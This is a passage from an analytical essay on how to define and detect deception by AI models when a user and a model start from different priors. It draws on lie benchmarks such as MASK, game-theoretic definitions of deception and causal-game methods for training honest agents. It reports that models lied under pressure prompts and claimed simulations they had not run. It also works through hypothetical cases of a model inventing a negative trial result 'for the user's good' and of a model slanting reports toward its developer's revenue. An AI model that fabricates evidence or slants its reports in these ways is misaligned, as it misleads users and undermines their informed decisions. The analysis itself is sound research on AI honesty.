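The two studies differ in the age of their models and in the kind of question they ask. Potash's prompts contain the records needed to work out each probability, and they use fictional details so that a model cannot answer from memory. Filbry and colleagues' forecasting questions depend on opinions the model already holds, which are closer to a prior. Such opinions can be fragile. Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found in *Dutch Books for Language Models* that irrelevant details could make models' forecasts about stock returns ten times as incoherent.

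The sum above also illustrates the *martingale property*, that today's credence equals the expected later credence. A Bayesian can expect to change their mind, but not in a particular direction on average. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) tested this on models that reason in writing before answering. A second model estimated the credence expressed at each step, and the score measured how well the starting credence predicted the change. A score of 0.1 means that the change from a starting credence of 0.8 tends to be 0.06 higher than the change from 0.2. The score should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups covering six models, so the models tended to become more convinced of whatever they had started with. The score averaged 0.037 for forecasting questions and 0.103 for contested opinions from an online debating forum.

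They could still have updated well. The martingale property concerns what a reasoner expects under its own probabilities, while the score averages over actual questions. A perfect Bayesian whose initial forecasts were too close to 50% would also get a positive score, because the evidence would tend to move those forecasts towards 0% or 100%.

The martingale property also bears on whether a model has a prior at all. If the order of past observations doesn't affect a model's predictions, a theorem guarantees that the model predicts like a Bayesian with some prior. The martingale property guarantees a weaker version of this. Fabian Falck and others found in 2024 that language models violated the property on artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. In *From Drift to Coherence* (2026), Kim, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with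 its earlier answers included in its context. On average, its probabilities drifted over about the first five answers and then settled. Stable average probabilities are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove that it holds.

Bayesian updating is a separate skill, and models are now good at it. Filbry and colleagues gave models a prior over eight invented classes of protein, the likelihoods, and the results of experiments. Recent models calculated the posteriors almost exactly when they reasoned in writing, though models' answers were far from correct when they did not. In a harder version with no exact solution, models sometimes reported the results of simulations they had not run. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to the right answer once it could run code.

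*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models' roughly Bayesian updating deteriorated over long interactions, and *BayesBench* (2026) found that larger models could overreact to evidence in a coin task. A user and a model with the same prior and the same information could therefore still disagree because one of them had updated incorrectly.

### Eliciting a prior

An investigator can estimate a model's prior without asking for it. Suppose a model with a prior of 0.2 that a treatment works sees a trial result and picks a verdict at random according to its posterior, so that after a positive trial it says "works" 42.9% of the time. The investigator simulates a new trial as if the verdict were true and shows the result to the model in a fresh conversation. If they repeat this many times, the share of "works" verdicts will approach the prior of 20%, whatever the first result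 was.

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied this method to GPT-4, with 100 chains of 12 rounds each. In one task, GPT-4 saw a man's current age and predicted how long he would live. The next round used a random age between 1 and that prediction as the current age. Psychologists had already used the method on people, and GPT-4's priors looked similar to human priors for the strength of causes, the bias of coins and most everyday quantities. In the causal tasks, the recovered priors also predicted GPT-4's other judgements slightly better than a uniform prior did. The correlations were 0.86 against 0.85 when the possible cause produced an effect, and 0.79 against 0.72 when it prevented one.

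The reigns of the pharaohs were an exception. People overestimate their length because they apply modern expectations about lifespan to ancient Egypt, and GPT-4's predictions were more accurate. Here a model and a typical user would start with different probabilities, but the difference may only reflect that GPT-4 had read more about ancient Egypt.

The method assumes that the model samples its answers from its posterior. A model that always gave the more probable verdict would answer "fails" after either trial result, since both 0.429 and 0.077 are below one half, and the chain would yield an estimated prior of 0. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) re-examines the coin task because models sometimes answer deterministically. The method also assumes that the model uses the same likelihoods as the investigator.

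### How lie tests establish what a model believes

To test whether a model is lying, researchers have to establish what it believes before comparing that with what it says. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, do this for 1,500 examples, each about a fact with a known answer. They use a *pressure prompt* to give the model an incentive to say something false. They also ask about the same fact three times in separate neutral prompts, and add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. Another language model converts each response into a definite answer, or records that there is none. If the neutral answers are inconsistent, the model has "no belief" and cannot count as lying. If they are consistent, a statement made under pressure that contradicts them counts as a lie.

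Ten prominent models released in 2024 and early 2025 lied in between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63% (Grok 2) of examples. As a check, the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied. Its answers agreed with the test's classification 83.6% of the time.

The comparison fails if the pressure prompt changes what the model believes. Suppose the neutral prompts show that the model expects the treatment to fail, and the pressure prompt mentions two positive trials. The model's credence would rise from 0.2 to 0.692, and it could sincerely say that the treatment works, but the test would record a lie. Ren and colleagues therefore exclude prompts that contain claims of new evidence and questions whose answers are widely debated. These precautions are sensible, but they also exclude the conversations in which a user and a model are most likely to have different priors. MASK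 also records definite answers, so it would not detect a model that had a credence of 0.429 and claimed 0.2.

A model's beliefs can change without any new evidence about the question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers a model that changes its answer after being given a persona. The persona might have made it lie, changed its belief, or led it to play a role without meaning what it says. *Did you lie?* (2026) points out that different beliefs can produce the same behaviour, and that starting the model's reply with part of an answer may change the belief a researcher is trying to measure.

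Smolin and Wilder had two models write several independent pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning explained about half of the variation in the answers. A model might therefore reach different credences in a neutral conversation and a pressured one by chance. Repeating the neutral question helps identify beliefs that are stable under neutral prompts, but it cannot show that the model still had the same belief when it made the suspect statement.

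### Training as prior or as evidence

A real model's credence about the treatment before it sees the trial would come mostly from its training. In *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the text in a huge collection of documents. We could regard what it learns either as its prior or as information that the user lacks.

Work on how models learn from a prompt usually takes the first view. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the mixture of tasks in pretraining acts as a prior, and a well-trained model responds to examples in a prompt roughly as if it were updating that prior by Bayes' rule. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model for which this is literally true by design. Each of the model's training texts comes from a new artificial language, drawn from a distribution the researchers chose. The best possible predictor for such texts uses this distribution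 as its prior and updates it by Bayes' rule.

Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, describe training data as part of a model's evidence. This also seems natural, since the text may include trial reports and drug reviews, and we would call a person who had read those better informed.

Both views can explain the model's credence of 0.2. It might have a prior of 0.2, or it might have started with the user's prior of 0.8 and read material with a combined likelihood ratio of 1/16, which turns odds of 4 into odds of 1/4. In either case, the positive trial takes it to 0.429. But the listener standard asks what the user would have concluded from the speaker's evidence, and its answer depends on which view we take:

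| | Training is the prior | Training is evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Model's credence after the trial | 0.429 | 0.429 |
| User's credence after the model's report | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| User's credence if they had all the model's evidence | 0.923 | 0.429 |

If training is the prior, the model told the user everything relevant, but if training is evidence, the model reported one favourable result and left out a larger body of unfavourable material. Given all the evidence, the user would have declined the treatment, since they accept only when their credence is above 2/3. The truth standard and the speaker standard each give the same verdict on both views, because neither depends on where the model's credence came from.

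The verdicts differ because a speaker cannot withhold a prior in the sense that it can withhold information. If the model has information about a failed trial, it can describe the trial, and the user can update on it. A prior contains no further evidence to share. The model can conceal its prior, and the user may then misinterpret its opinion, as in the earlier case where good news looked like bad news. But learning that the model's prior was 0.2 gives the user no reason to abandon their own prior of 0.8, unless they take it as a sign that the model has information they lack.

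If we treat all of a model's training as evidence, the listener standard is unusable. We would need to know what the user would conclude after reading the entire training set, and no message could convey it all. Treating all of it as prior instead is too lenient. A model that remembered a failed trial of the treatment in question could leave it out, and this wouldn't count as withholding evidence.

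A more workable approach is to consider which facts the model could give the user. If it can recall three failed trials of the drug, and the user would accept their likelihoods, those trials are information. If the user already knows the records of all candidate drugs and of similar drugs, and the model only gives more weight to the first record, the remaining disagreement is about priors. Anything in the current conversation that is hidden from the user, such as a document supplied by the company that runs the model, is clearly information.

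This approach also has difficulties, because a model may be unable to identify which texts produced its credence, and its stated reasons may not be the real ones. Developers also later adjust models using people's ratings of their answers, which, as Herrmann and Levinstein note, makes the models better at telling users what they want to hear. If this training changed the model's credence in the treatment, the change would not reflect evidence about whether the treatment works.

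Lipman's theorem showed that an auditor who observes only a few levels of belief can rarely tell different priors from different information. A developer can also search the training data. If it finds reports of failed trials of this treatment, at least part of the model's low credence may come from information that the user lacks. If it finds nothing about the treatment, the model must have generalised from other drugs, and the developer would have to ask whether the user knows about those drugs too.

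## Lying, and moving the listener away from the truth

An investigator who knows what the model and the user believe still needs a rule for deciding which messages deceive. The truth standard is the simplest kind of rule because it compares the listener's beliefs with the actual state. *Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) develops such a rule for a speaker who observes the state and a listener who does not. The rule still works when the two have different priors, as long as the speaker knows the state. But a model that has seen one trial does not know whether the treatment works, and in such cases both the truth standard and the speaker standard misjudge some very simple messages.

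### Sobel's definitions

Sobel assumes that some messages have an *accepted meaning*, which is a set of states. A message is true if that set contains the actual state and a *lie* if it doesn't. It is the *whole truth* if the set contains only the actual state. A student who scored 40 on an exam and says they scored above 30 has told the truth but not the whole truth.

This definition does not mention the speaker's aims or the listener's reaction, although many philosophers think a liar must intend to deceive. Sobel cites a study in which Linda Coleman and Paul Kay asked people to judge eight stories. The stories varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie, but the speaker's belief mattered most. Sobel's speaker knows the state, and so believes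 a statement is false exactly when it is false.

Deception depends on what the listener comes to believe. Write μ(· | m) for the listener's credences after message m. Then m is *deceptive* if the speaker could have sent another message n such that

μ(· | m) = p × μ(· | n) + (1 − p) × ρ

Here p is at least 0 and less than 1, ρ is a set of credences that gives the actual state probability zero, and the listener would give the actual state positive probability after n. The listener's beliefs after m are a mixture of the beliefs n would have produced and completely wrong beliefs.

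With two states, ρ must be certainty in the false state, so mixing it into the listener's belief lowers their credence in the truth. A message is therefore deceptive exactly when another available message would have left the listener more confident of the truth.

With three states, a lower credence in the truth is not enough to make one message deceptive relative to another. Suppose a treatment might cure a patient, help a little or do nothing, and it will in fact cure the patient. One message would leave the patient's credences in these outcomes at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and another would leave them at 0.4, 0.6 and 0. The second message makes the patient less confident of a cure, but it also rules out the false possibility that the treatment does nothing. It is not deceptive relative to the first, because mixing wrong beliefs into the first set of credences could not produce the second. Any such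 mixture that ruled out "does nothing" would also reduce the credence in a cure to zero.

Sobel compares a message with the other messages the speaker could have sent, and does not use the listener's prior as the baseline. He considered calling a message deceptive if it leaves the listener's beliefs less accurate than the prior. He objected that this definition could count a message as deceptive even if it had no influence on the listener, and could leave a speaker with no way to avoid deceiving. Under his own definition, a speaker with finitely many messages always has one that is not deceptive, and nobody can deceive a listener who ignores every message.

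Whether telling only part of the truth counts as deception can depend on what the listener's resulting beliefs are compared with. Those beliefs may be more accurate than the listener's prior, but Sobel counts the partial disclosure as deceptive if full disclosure would have made them more accurate still. Under the US Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy on deception, omitting information can also be deceptive.

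Sobel's definition works when the user and the model have different priors, provided the model knows the state. The model's prior then has no effect on whether a message counts as deceptive. The user's prior matters only because it helps determine what the user would believe after each message.

### Lies and deception that the listener expects

A lie need not deceive anyone. In what Sobel calls puffery, every referee exaggerates a candidate's abilities by the same amount, so an employer can correct for it and form an accurate opinion. The referees are lying, because the accepted meaning of their words overstates the candidate's abilities, but no other letter would have left the employer better informed.

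A speaker can also deceive a listener who knows exactly how the speaker behaves. In an *equilibrium* of a game, each party does the best they can given the other's behaviour, and the listener updates correctly on the speaker's messages. Sobel gives an example with two states and two messages, which we can adapt to the treatment. Suppose the model knows whether the treatment works. The model always says "works" when the treatment works, and says "works" or "fails" with equal probability when the treatment fails.

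The user starts with a credence of 0.8 that the treatment works and expects to hear "works" with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. Hearing "works" raises their credence to 0.8/0.9, or 0.889, while hearing "fails" lowers it to 0. If the treatment fails and the model says "works", the user gives the truth a probability of only 0.111, although hearing "fails" would have made them certain of it. The message is deceptive even though the user made no mistake, because they knew that "works" is sometimes false but could not tell when.

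The user may still be better off listening. With the payoffs from the treatment example, taking the treatment without any advice has an expected value of 0.4. Taking it only when the model's answer is "works" has an expected value of 0.6, because the model's warnings prevent half of the bad outcomes. If we instead defined deception as requiring an irrational belief, it could not happen in equilibrium, so bluffing in poker between players who know that their opponents bluff would not count as deception.

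### Skyrms's mating game

Sobel does not require the speaker to gain from deceiving. Researchers on animal signals often do require this, because they want to include animals that mislead without intending to. The philosopher Brian Skyrms gave an influential formal version of the requirement in his book *Signals* (2010). *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, by Fallis and Lewis, explains and criticises his version.

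According to Skyrms, a signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the actual state or raises the probability of any other state. Such a signal is deceptive if the sender uses it systematically and gains from it while the receiver loses. Skyrms measures the gain and the loss against what each party would have received if the receiver had known the state for certain.

Fallis and Lewis illustrate this with an imaginary species whose females are terrestrial, amphibious or aquatic, each with probability 1/3. A female sends a signal, and the male then chooses where to mate. The table gives the female's payoff followed by the male's:

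| Female's type | Dry land | Water | Beach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 2, 10 | 0, 0 | 10, 8 |
| Amphibious | 0, 0 | 2, 10 | 10, 8 |
| Aquatic | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |

Suppose terrestrial and amphibious females send the same signal, and aquatic females send a different one. After the shared signal, the male gives each of these two types probability 1/2 and chooses the beach. If the female is amphibious, the signal has raised his credence in a false state (that she is terrestrial) from 1/3 to 1/2. She gets 10 and he gets 8. If he had known her type, she would have got 2 and he would have got 10. Skyrms therefore counts the signal as deceptive. He also modified the game so that he counted every signal as deceptive, and used this version to dispute Kant's claim that universal deception is impossible.

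Fallis and Lewis reply that the male has learned something and has not been misled. They compare him to someone looking for a ball under one of three cups who turns over the third and finds nothing. That person's credences move from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0, as the male's do. The remaining false possibility has become more probable, but only because the other was ruled out, and the true possibility has become more probable in the same proportion. It is hard to see how ruling out a false possibility could move anyone further from the truth.

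Skyrms's test also gives strange results when evidence arrives in steps. Suppose the first of three states is the actual one. A move from 1/3 each to 2/5, 2/5 and 1/5 counts as misleading because the second state gains probability. Moving back to 1/3 each would also count as misleading, because the third state gains probability.

Fallis and Lewis have a separate objection to Skyrms's measure of benefit. In another of their games, a misleading signal gives the sender 4 in a certain state, where the sender would have got 0 if the receiver had known the truth. But a different signal, which leaves the receiver's credences unchanged, would have given the sender 12. The misleading signal also gives the sender less than the average of 4.5 the sender gets in that state, so evolution would tend to eliminate it. Fallis and Lewis conclude that the sender may be using it by mistake.

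### Measuring accuracy

In Fallis and Lewis's repaired version, a signal is misleading if it makes the receiver's credences as a whole less accurate. Philosophers have proposed several measures of accuracy. One uses only the credence in the actual state. Another, the Brier rule, adds up the squared differences between each credence and the value it should have, which is 1 for the actual state and 0 for the others. Fallis and Lewis do not choose between these measures. They also require that the sender benefit in a way that explains why it keeps using the signal. They no longer require harm to the receiver, since people sometimes deceive someone for that person's own good.

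The shared signal in the mating game is no longer deceptive, but a variation on it is. Suppose terrestrial females send signal A with probability 7/9 and signal B with probability 2/9, amphibious females do the reverse, and aquatic females send signal C. When an amphibious female sends A, the male's credence that she is amphibious falls from 1/3 to 2/9. He still chooses the beach, which gives her the maximum payoff of 10, so she has no reason to change her behaviour. A is also deceptive under Sobel's definition, because B would have raised the male's credence in the truth to 7/9.

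The repaired definition gives a less natural result for fireflies. Female fireflies of one species imitate the mating signal of another, then eat the males that approach. Zack M. Davis's *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a numerical example. A male exploring part of a forest assigns probability 1/3 to a mate being there, 1/6 to a predator and 1/2 to nothing. When predators first imitate the signal, he still takes it to mean a mate, so his credence in a predator falls to zero. After his species has adapted to the imitation, he responds to the signal by assigning 2/3 to a mate and 1/3 to a predator. If a predator sent it, his credences have become more accurate, so the repaired definition doesn't count the signal as deceptive.

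Fallis and Lewis accept that the predator is then sneaky but no longer deceptive. Under Sobel's definition, the signal could still be deceptive if the predator had another flash available that the male would recognise as a predator's. *Deception as Mimicry* treats deception as a form of mimicry. The predator still imitates a mate after the male's species has adapted, which may be why the case continues to look deceptive.

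A commenter on Davis's essay gives a case where the choice of accuracy measure matters. Someone is looking for an object that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west, and asks a witness who knows where it is. Two thirds of witnesses tell the truth, and the rest point in the opposite direction. The object is in the north, and a lying witness says "south". The seeker's credence in north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but their credence in south rises to 2/3, so they walk the wrong way.

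The seeker has become more accurate if we measure only their credence in the truth, but less accurate by the Brier rule, under which their error rises from 0.75 to 0.89. Sobel's definition counts the message as deceptive without using either measure. If the witness had said "north", the seeker would have given north a probability of 2/3, and the seeker's actual belief is an equal mixture of that belief and certainty in south. This is a good reason to compare a message with its alternatives rather than with the listener's prior.

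### Deception in a fair arrangement

Martínez (2019), in *Deception as Cooperation*, shows that signals can be deceptive by these definitions even when the sender and receiver have found a fair compromise. In the mating game, the arrangement in which terrestrial and amphibious females share a signal gives females an average payoff of 10 and males 8.67. If amphibious females share a signal with aquatic ones instead, the averages are 4.67 and 10. Martínez considers a compromise exactly halfway between these, which gives females 7.33 and males 9.33. The sender's type determines how often she sends each signal, and the male goes where the signal directs him:

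| Female's type | "Dry land" | "Water" | "Beach" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrestrial | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Amphibious | 0% | 70% | 30% |
| Aquatic | 0% | 100% | 0% |

After "beach", the male gives probability 0.7 to the female being terrestrial and 0.3 to her being amphibious. If she is amphibious, his credence in the truth has fallen slightly, from 0.333 to 0.3. Martínez checks three accuracy measures and finds that the male's new credences are less accurate on all of them. The female benefits, getting 10 from this signal compared with an average of 4.4 across the signals that amphibious females send, so evolution would favour it.

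Martínez accepts that misleading someone for one's own benefit is an important part of what deception means. He objects to concluding from individual signals that the sender is manipulating the receiver, because any manipulation in one direction would have to be balanced by an equal amount in the other, and both parties do well overall. The objection seems right, but it doesn't undermine the definitions as definitions of deception. It means that an investigator who finds a deceptive message from a model should examine the model's whole pattern of behaviour before concluding that it exploits its users.

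### When the speaker is unsure of the state

In all these games, the speaker observes the actual state, but the model in the treatment example has seen only a trial result, which is wrong a quarter of the time.

Suppose the treatment works, but the trial is negative and the model honestly reports the result. The user's belief that the treatment works falls from 0.8 to 0.571, further from the truth. If the model had falsely reported a positive trial, that belief would have risen to 0.923. By Sobel's rule for two states, the honest report is deceptive and the false one is not.

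A model that shared the user's prior of 0.8 would receive the same verdict for the same report, so different priors do not cause this problem. The model also cannot follow the rule, because it would need to know already whether the treatment works. To avoid deceiving the user, it would have to report a positive trial whenever the treatment works and a negative trial whenever it fails, whatever the trial showed.

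Requiring that the speaker benefit only partly prevents honest reports from counting as deception. An honest report that misleads is usually an accident, and Fallis and Lewis would not count it as deception. But suppose the model's developer earns money when users decline the treatment, and has trained the model to report negative trials for that reason. The model would then benefit from the practice of reporting negative trials, including misleading ones. It might deserve blame for omitting positive trials, but an honest report of a negative trial should not become deceptive just because the trial was wrong.

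In a later section on extensions of his model, Sobel suggests that uncertain speakers' statements could refer to what they have observed. A report of a negative trial is then a lie only if the trial was not negative, whether or not the treatment works. When speakers and listeners have different priors, he suggests applying his definitions using the speaker's beliefs. He notes that a speaker might then intend to deceive and fail.

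### A false report that brings the listener closer

A definition of deception can adopt the speaker's perspective by comparing the listener's beliefs with the speaker's own credence instead of the truth. In *A Criteron for Deception*, Mariven (2026) proposes that a message is deceptive if the speaker expects it to move the listener's beliefs further from the speaker's. This definition can apply to AI models because it doesn't require the speaker to know the truth or have human-like intentions. It also doesn't count sincerely passing on a falsehood as deception.

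Mariven restates the criterion using *surprise*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the credence someone gave to what turned out to be true. A message is deceptive if the speaker expects it to increase the listener's surprise on learning the truth. To calculate this expectation, we weight each possible outcome by the speaker's credence in it.

Now suppose the trial is positive, so the model's credence is 0.429. The model can say nothing, report the trial truthfully, or report a negative trial. Assume the user believes any report and infers nothing from silence.

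| Model's report | User's credence | Distance from the model's credence | Surprise the model expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.37 | 1.02 |
| Positive trial (true) | 0.923 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Negative trial (false) | 0.571 | 0.14 | 0.72 |

Under the speaker standard, the truthful report counts as deceptive. The false report does not, and it leaves the user closer to the model's credence than either alternative. So a model can lie about a trial without counting as deceptive. The truth standard had the opposite problem, since an honest model counted as deceptive under it when the trial was unlucky.

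The model could have a benevolent reason for the lie, since at 0.571 the user declines the treatment and so avoids a choice that the model expects to be harmful. But inventing a bad trial result is still deception, even if it is meant to stop someone from making a mistake.

The example does not depend on an extreme difference between the priors. With the user's prior at 0.8, the false report brings the user closer to the model's credence whenever the model's prior is below about 0.5. After the truthful report, the user's odds are still 16 times the model's. The false report divides the user's odds by 3 when the actual evidence should have multiplied them by 3, so they end up 9 times lower than after the truthful report. The ratio between the user's odds and the model's therefore falls from 16 to 16/9, because the disagreement the lie creates about the evidence offsets part of the disagreement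 about priors.

*AI Deception* avoids this particular comparison because its condition on beliefs requires only that the listener's belief be misaligned with the speaker's. It also requires that the listener act rationally on that belief and that the action actually or potentially benefit the speaker. But when a user and a model have different priors, their beliefs will usually differ after any report, honest or not. The condition on beliefs then rules out almost nothing, and whether a report counts as deception depends mainly on who benefits. If the model gained something when the user took the treatment, its truthful report of a positive trial would meet all three conditions.

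### Why a common prior hides the problem

If the user and the model had shared a prior, and the trial had been the model's only private information, the false report could not have brought the user closer to the model's credence. We can prove this if we assume that the user has no private information and believes the report.

Let P be the common prior over states and trial results, let W be the state in which the treatment works, and let e be the result the model saw. The model's credence is then P(W | e). If the model reports e truthfully, the user updates the same distribution P on the same result, so the user's credence is also P(W | e). The distance between them is zero. If the model reports a different result e′, the user's credence becomes P(W | e′), and the distance is

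|P(W | e′) − P(W | e)|

This cannot be less than zero, so the false report cannot bring the user closer than the truthful one. It can bring the user equally close only if both results support the treatment to the same degree. With a shared prior of 0.8 and a positive trial, the truthful report leaves a distance of 0 and the false report a distance of 0.35. The argument also holds with more than two states, and for any measure of distance that is zero only when two sets of credences are identical.

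When the user and the model have different priors, they can update on the same result and still hold different beliefs. Telling the truth then no longer reduces the distance between their beliefs to zero, so a lie could reduce it further.

The condition about the model's private information is also necessary. Suppose the model's 0.2 instead reflects the user's prior of 0.8 and unfavourable evidence that only the model has read. The figures in the table stay the same, and a false report of a negative trial again brings the user closer to 0.429, this time despite the common prior. But the model could do better honestly by describing both the unfavourable evidence and the trial, which would take the user to exactly 0.429.

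Comparing the user's credence directly with the model's can also give the wrong result when the user has private information. Suppose the common prior is 0.5, the user has privately seen two positive trials, and the model has seen one other positive trial. The model's credence is 0.75 and the user's is 0.9. A truthful report takes the user to 0.964, which is correct given all three trials. A false report takes the user to 0.75, the same as the model's credence. The comparison therefore favours the lie, even though the user's credence differs from the model's only because the user has seen more trials.

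Mariven notices a similar difficulty when a patient describes heart symptoms to a cardiologist. The patient expects the cardiologist to become confident of a diagnosis that the patient currently thinks unlikely, so their beliefs will diverge. But the patient also expects the cardiologist to be less surprised by the truth. The version of the criterion based on expected surprise therefore gives the right answer, as long as the patient takes into account that the cardiologist's beliefs depend on what is actually wrong.

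Under a common prior, this version also handles the user who has seen two trials. If the model's report covers all its private information, a truthful report leaves the user with the correct credence given the combined information, whatever the user has seen. No other credence has a lower expected surprise under the common prior, so a lie cannot do better in expectation. With different priors, this is no longer guaranteed. In the original treatment example, the expected surprise by the model's credence is 1.50 after the truth and 0.72 after the lie.

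### Deceiving someone about the evidence

By the model's standards, the false report improves the user's belief about the treatment, but it gives them a completely wrong belief about the trial. We can detect this by following Sobel's suggestion about uncertain speakers and treating the trial result, which the model knows, as the state. A truthful report leaves the user certain of the actual result, while the false report leaves them certain of the wrong one, so the false report is both a lie and deceptive. This conclusion does not depend on either party's prior or on whether the treatment works. It agrees with the listener standard, which is also based on what the user would have believed had they seen the trial.

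The distinction matters even when the speaker knows the answer to the main question. *Formalizing Deception* considers Bob, a murder suspect who knows he is innocent. If Bob truthfully admits to being the last person seen with the victim, he makes the investigator more suspicious. A definition based on the investigator's belief about his guilt may therefore count the admission as deceptive. If he invents a convincing alibi, the investigator moves closer to the truth about his guilt, so the definition does not count the alibi as deceptive, even though it deceives the investigator about where Bob was.

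Changing the state in this way works less well when the model's credence comes from training and the model cannot identify a particular piece of evidence for it. The model might then say only that it gives the treatment an 8% chance of working when its credence is 43%. Sobel is unsure whether to call such statements lies. He would like to say that a weather forecaster lies by reporting a 5% chance of rain when their information implies 95%, but an observer may be unable to prove what that information implied. He can include these cases formally by treating the speaker's possible credences as the states.

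If the user knows that the model's prior was 0.2, they infer from a report of 8% that the trial was negative, and they move their own credence to 0.571. This is again closer to the model's real credence of 0.429 than they would have been if the model had told the truth. If the state is taken to be the model's credence, the model has deceived them, because they now believe that its credence is about 0.08. However, applying this test would require measuring the model's credence to within a few percentage points, and tests such as MASK record only definite answers.

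## Deception as an intentionally caused false belief

Most of the definitions in the previous section compare beliefs, regardless of why the speaker sent the message. Many philosophers consider the speaker's reason essential. James Mahon sets out the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy: to deceive someone is to intentionally give them a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. By this definition, a model that honestly reports a misleading trial does not deceive the user, because it does not intend them to believe anything false.

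This definition combines the truth standard, under which the listener's belief must be false, with the speaker standard, under which the speaker must disbelieve it. Unlike "lie", "deceive" is a success verb. A pupil who falsely tells a friend that she has no homework has lied even if the friend doesn't believe her, but has deceived the friend only if the friend does. Deception doesn't require words, since someone can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if to leave on holiday.

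### Disputed conditions

Philosophers disagree about almost every part of the definition. In one version that Thomas Carson discusses, the speaker does not have to think the belief is false, as long as they do not think it is true. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is. If the bridge is dangerous, he has deceived her under this version. Another version also covers causing someone to keep a false belief that they might otherwise have lost.

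Mahon adds that the deceiver must cause the false belief through evidence that they have brought about. If Andrew makes Ben believe that there are vampires in England by operating on his brain, or by getting him to read someone else's book, Andrew has not deceived Ben about vampires, but he would have if he had written the book himself.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan give the broadest account. They think a person can deceive, even unintentionally, by making someone lose a true belief, preventing them from gaining one, or allowing a false belief to continue. Mahon replies that hiding a newspaper report of a distant earthquake from someone keeps them ignorant of the earthquake but does not give them a false belief.

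These disputes matter more when people have different priors. Suppose the treatment does not work, and the model truthfully reports the positive trial to keep the user confident. The user already believed that the treatment works, so the report creates no new false belief but makes the existing one harder to correct. Without the report, a negative trial would lower the user's confidence from 0.8 to 0.571 and change their decision. With the report, their confidence rises to 0.923, and a negative trial would only lower it back to 0.8. If keeping someone in a false belief is enough for deception, the truthful report could be deceptive. Mahon's condition would probably exclude it because the model passed on a trial that already existed, though an invented trial would still count as deception.

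Chisholm and Feehan's account is too broad here. A model that expects the treatment to fail but does not argue with the user intentionally allows what it regards as a false belief to continue. So does a person who avoids discussing religion with a neighbour they disagree with.

### Belief and intention in causal games

Whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions in the ordinary sense is controversial, so *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) defines both in terms of behaviour. It uses *structural causal games*, which are diagrams with arrows showing how variables influence each other. Each variable represents a chance outcome, an agent's decision or a payoff. An agent's *policy* is its rule for making decisions based on what it observes.

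An agent believes a claim if it acts as it would have acted after observing that the claim was true, and would have acted differently after observing that it was false. An agent intends the outcomes that give it sufficient reason to prefer its policy to an alternative. If those outcomes were certain to happen anyway, the alternative would be just as good. A speaker deceives a listener about a claim if three conditions hold:

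- The speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision.
- The listener believes the claim, and it is false.
- The speaker does not believe the claim.

Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller, which is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, either defends or retreats. A target sees this choice but not the signaller's strength, then decides whether to attack. The target gets 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat.

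When the signaller is weak, it deceives the target. The target does not attack, just as it would not if it had observed that the signaller was strong, but it would have attacked if it had observed weakness. So the target falsely believes that the signaller is strong. We can check the signaller's intention by comparing its policy of always defending with the honest policy of retreating when weak. Always defending gives it 2.9 on average and honesty gives it 2.8, but honesty would give it 3 if the target were guaranteed not to attack. The signaller therefore intends to prevent an attack.

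Both types of signaller defend, so seeing the signaller defend leaves the target's credence that it is strong at 0.9, where it started. The signaller therefore has not created the target's false belief. Under the definition, the speaker must cause the listener's decision, but the false belief can come from anywhere. The definition therefore covers a speaker who keeps someone in a false belief, but it might also cover one who merely takes advantage of a mistake the listener had already made.

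Sahbane and colleagues used the definition to train agents not to deceive. Their program checks a policy in every possible state and rejects it if the three conditions ever hold together. The agents learned the best honest policy in the war game and one other simple game. Another method, which removes any incentive for the speaker to influence the listener, also worked in the war game. It failed in the second game because the speaker could score only by influencing the listener, so the speaker learned nothing.

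### The treatment example

Under the behavioural test, a user who takes the treatment counts as believing that it works, and a user who declines counts as believing that it fails. The user accepts only if their credence that the treatment works is above 2/3. At 0.571 they decline, so they count as believing that it fails, even though they think it is more likely to work.

The truthful report of a positive trial does not change the user's decision, because they would take the treatment at 0.8 anyway. The model therefore cannot intend to cause that decision by sending the report, and has not deceived the user.

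A false report of a negative trial does change the decision. Suppose the model sends it because, at 0.429, it expects the treatment to harm the user. The user now believes that the trial was negative, the model does not, and the model intends the user to decline the treatment. The model has therefore deceived the user about the trial, but not about the treatment, even if the treatment works. The model acts as it would if it had observed that the treatment fails, and it would have told the truth if it had observed that the treatment works. So if the treatment does work, the model and the user are both mistaken about it.

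The behavioural test of belief can make the definition count a truthful report as deception when the speaker does not care about the truth. Suppose the user and the model share a prior of 0.5 that a treatment works, and a positive trial raises both credences to 0.75, which is enough for the user to accept the treatment. The model reports the trial truthfully, but only because its developer earns money when users accept. It would have sent the same report after observing that the treatment fails, so by the test it does not believe that the treatment works, despite its credence of 0.75. If the treatment then fails, all three conditions of the definition hold, even though the user and the model have the same prior and the same evidence.

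### When the two sides misunderstand each other's game

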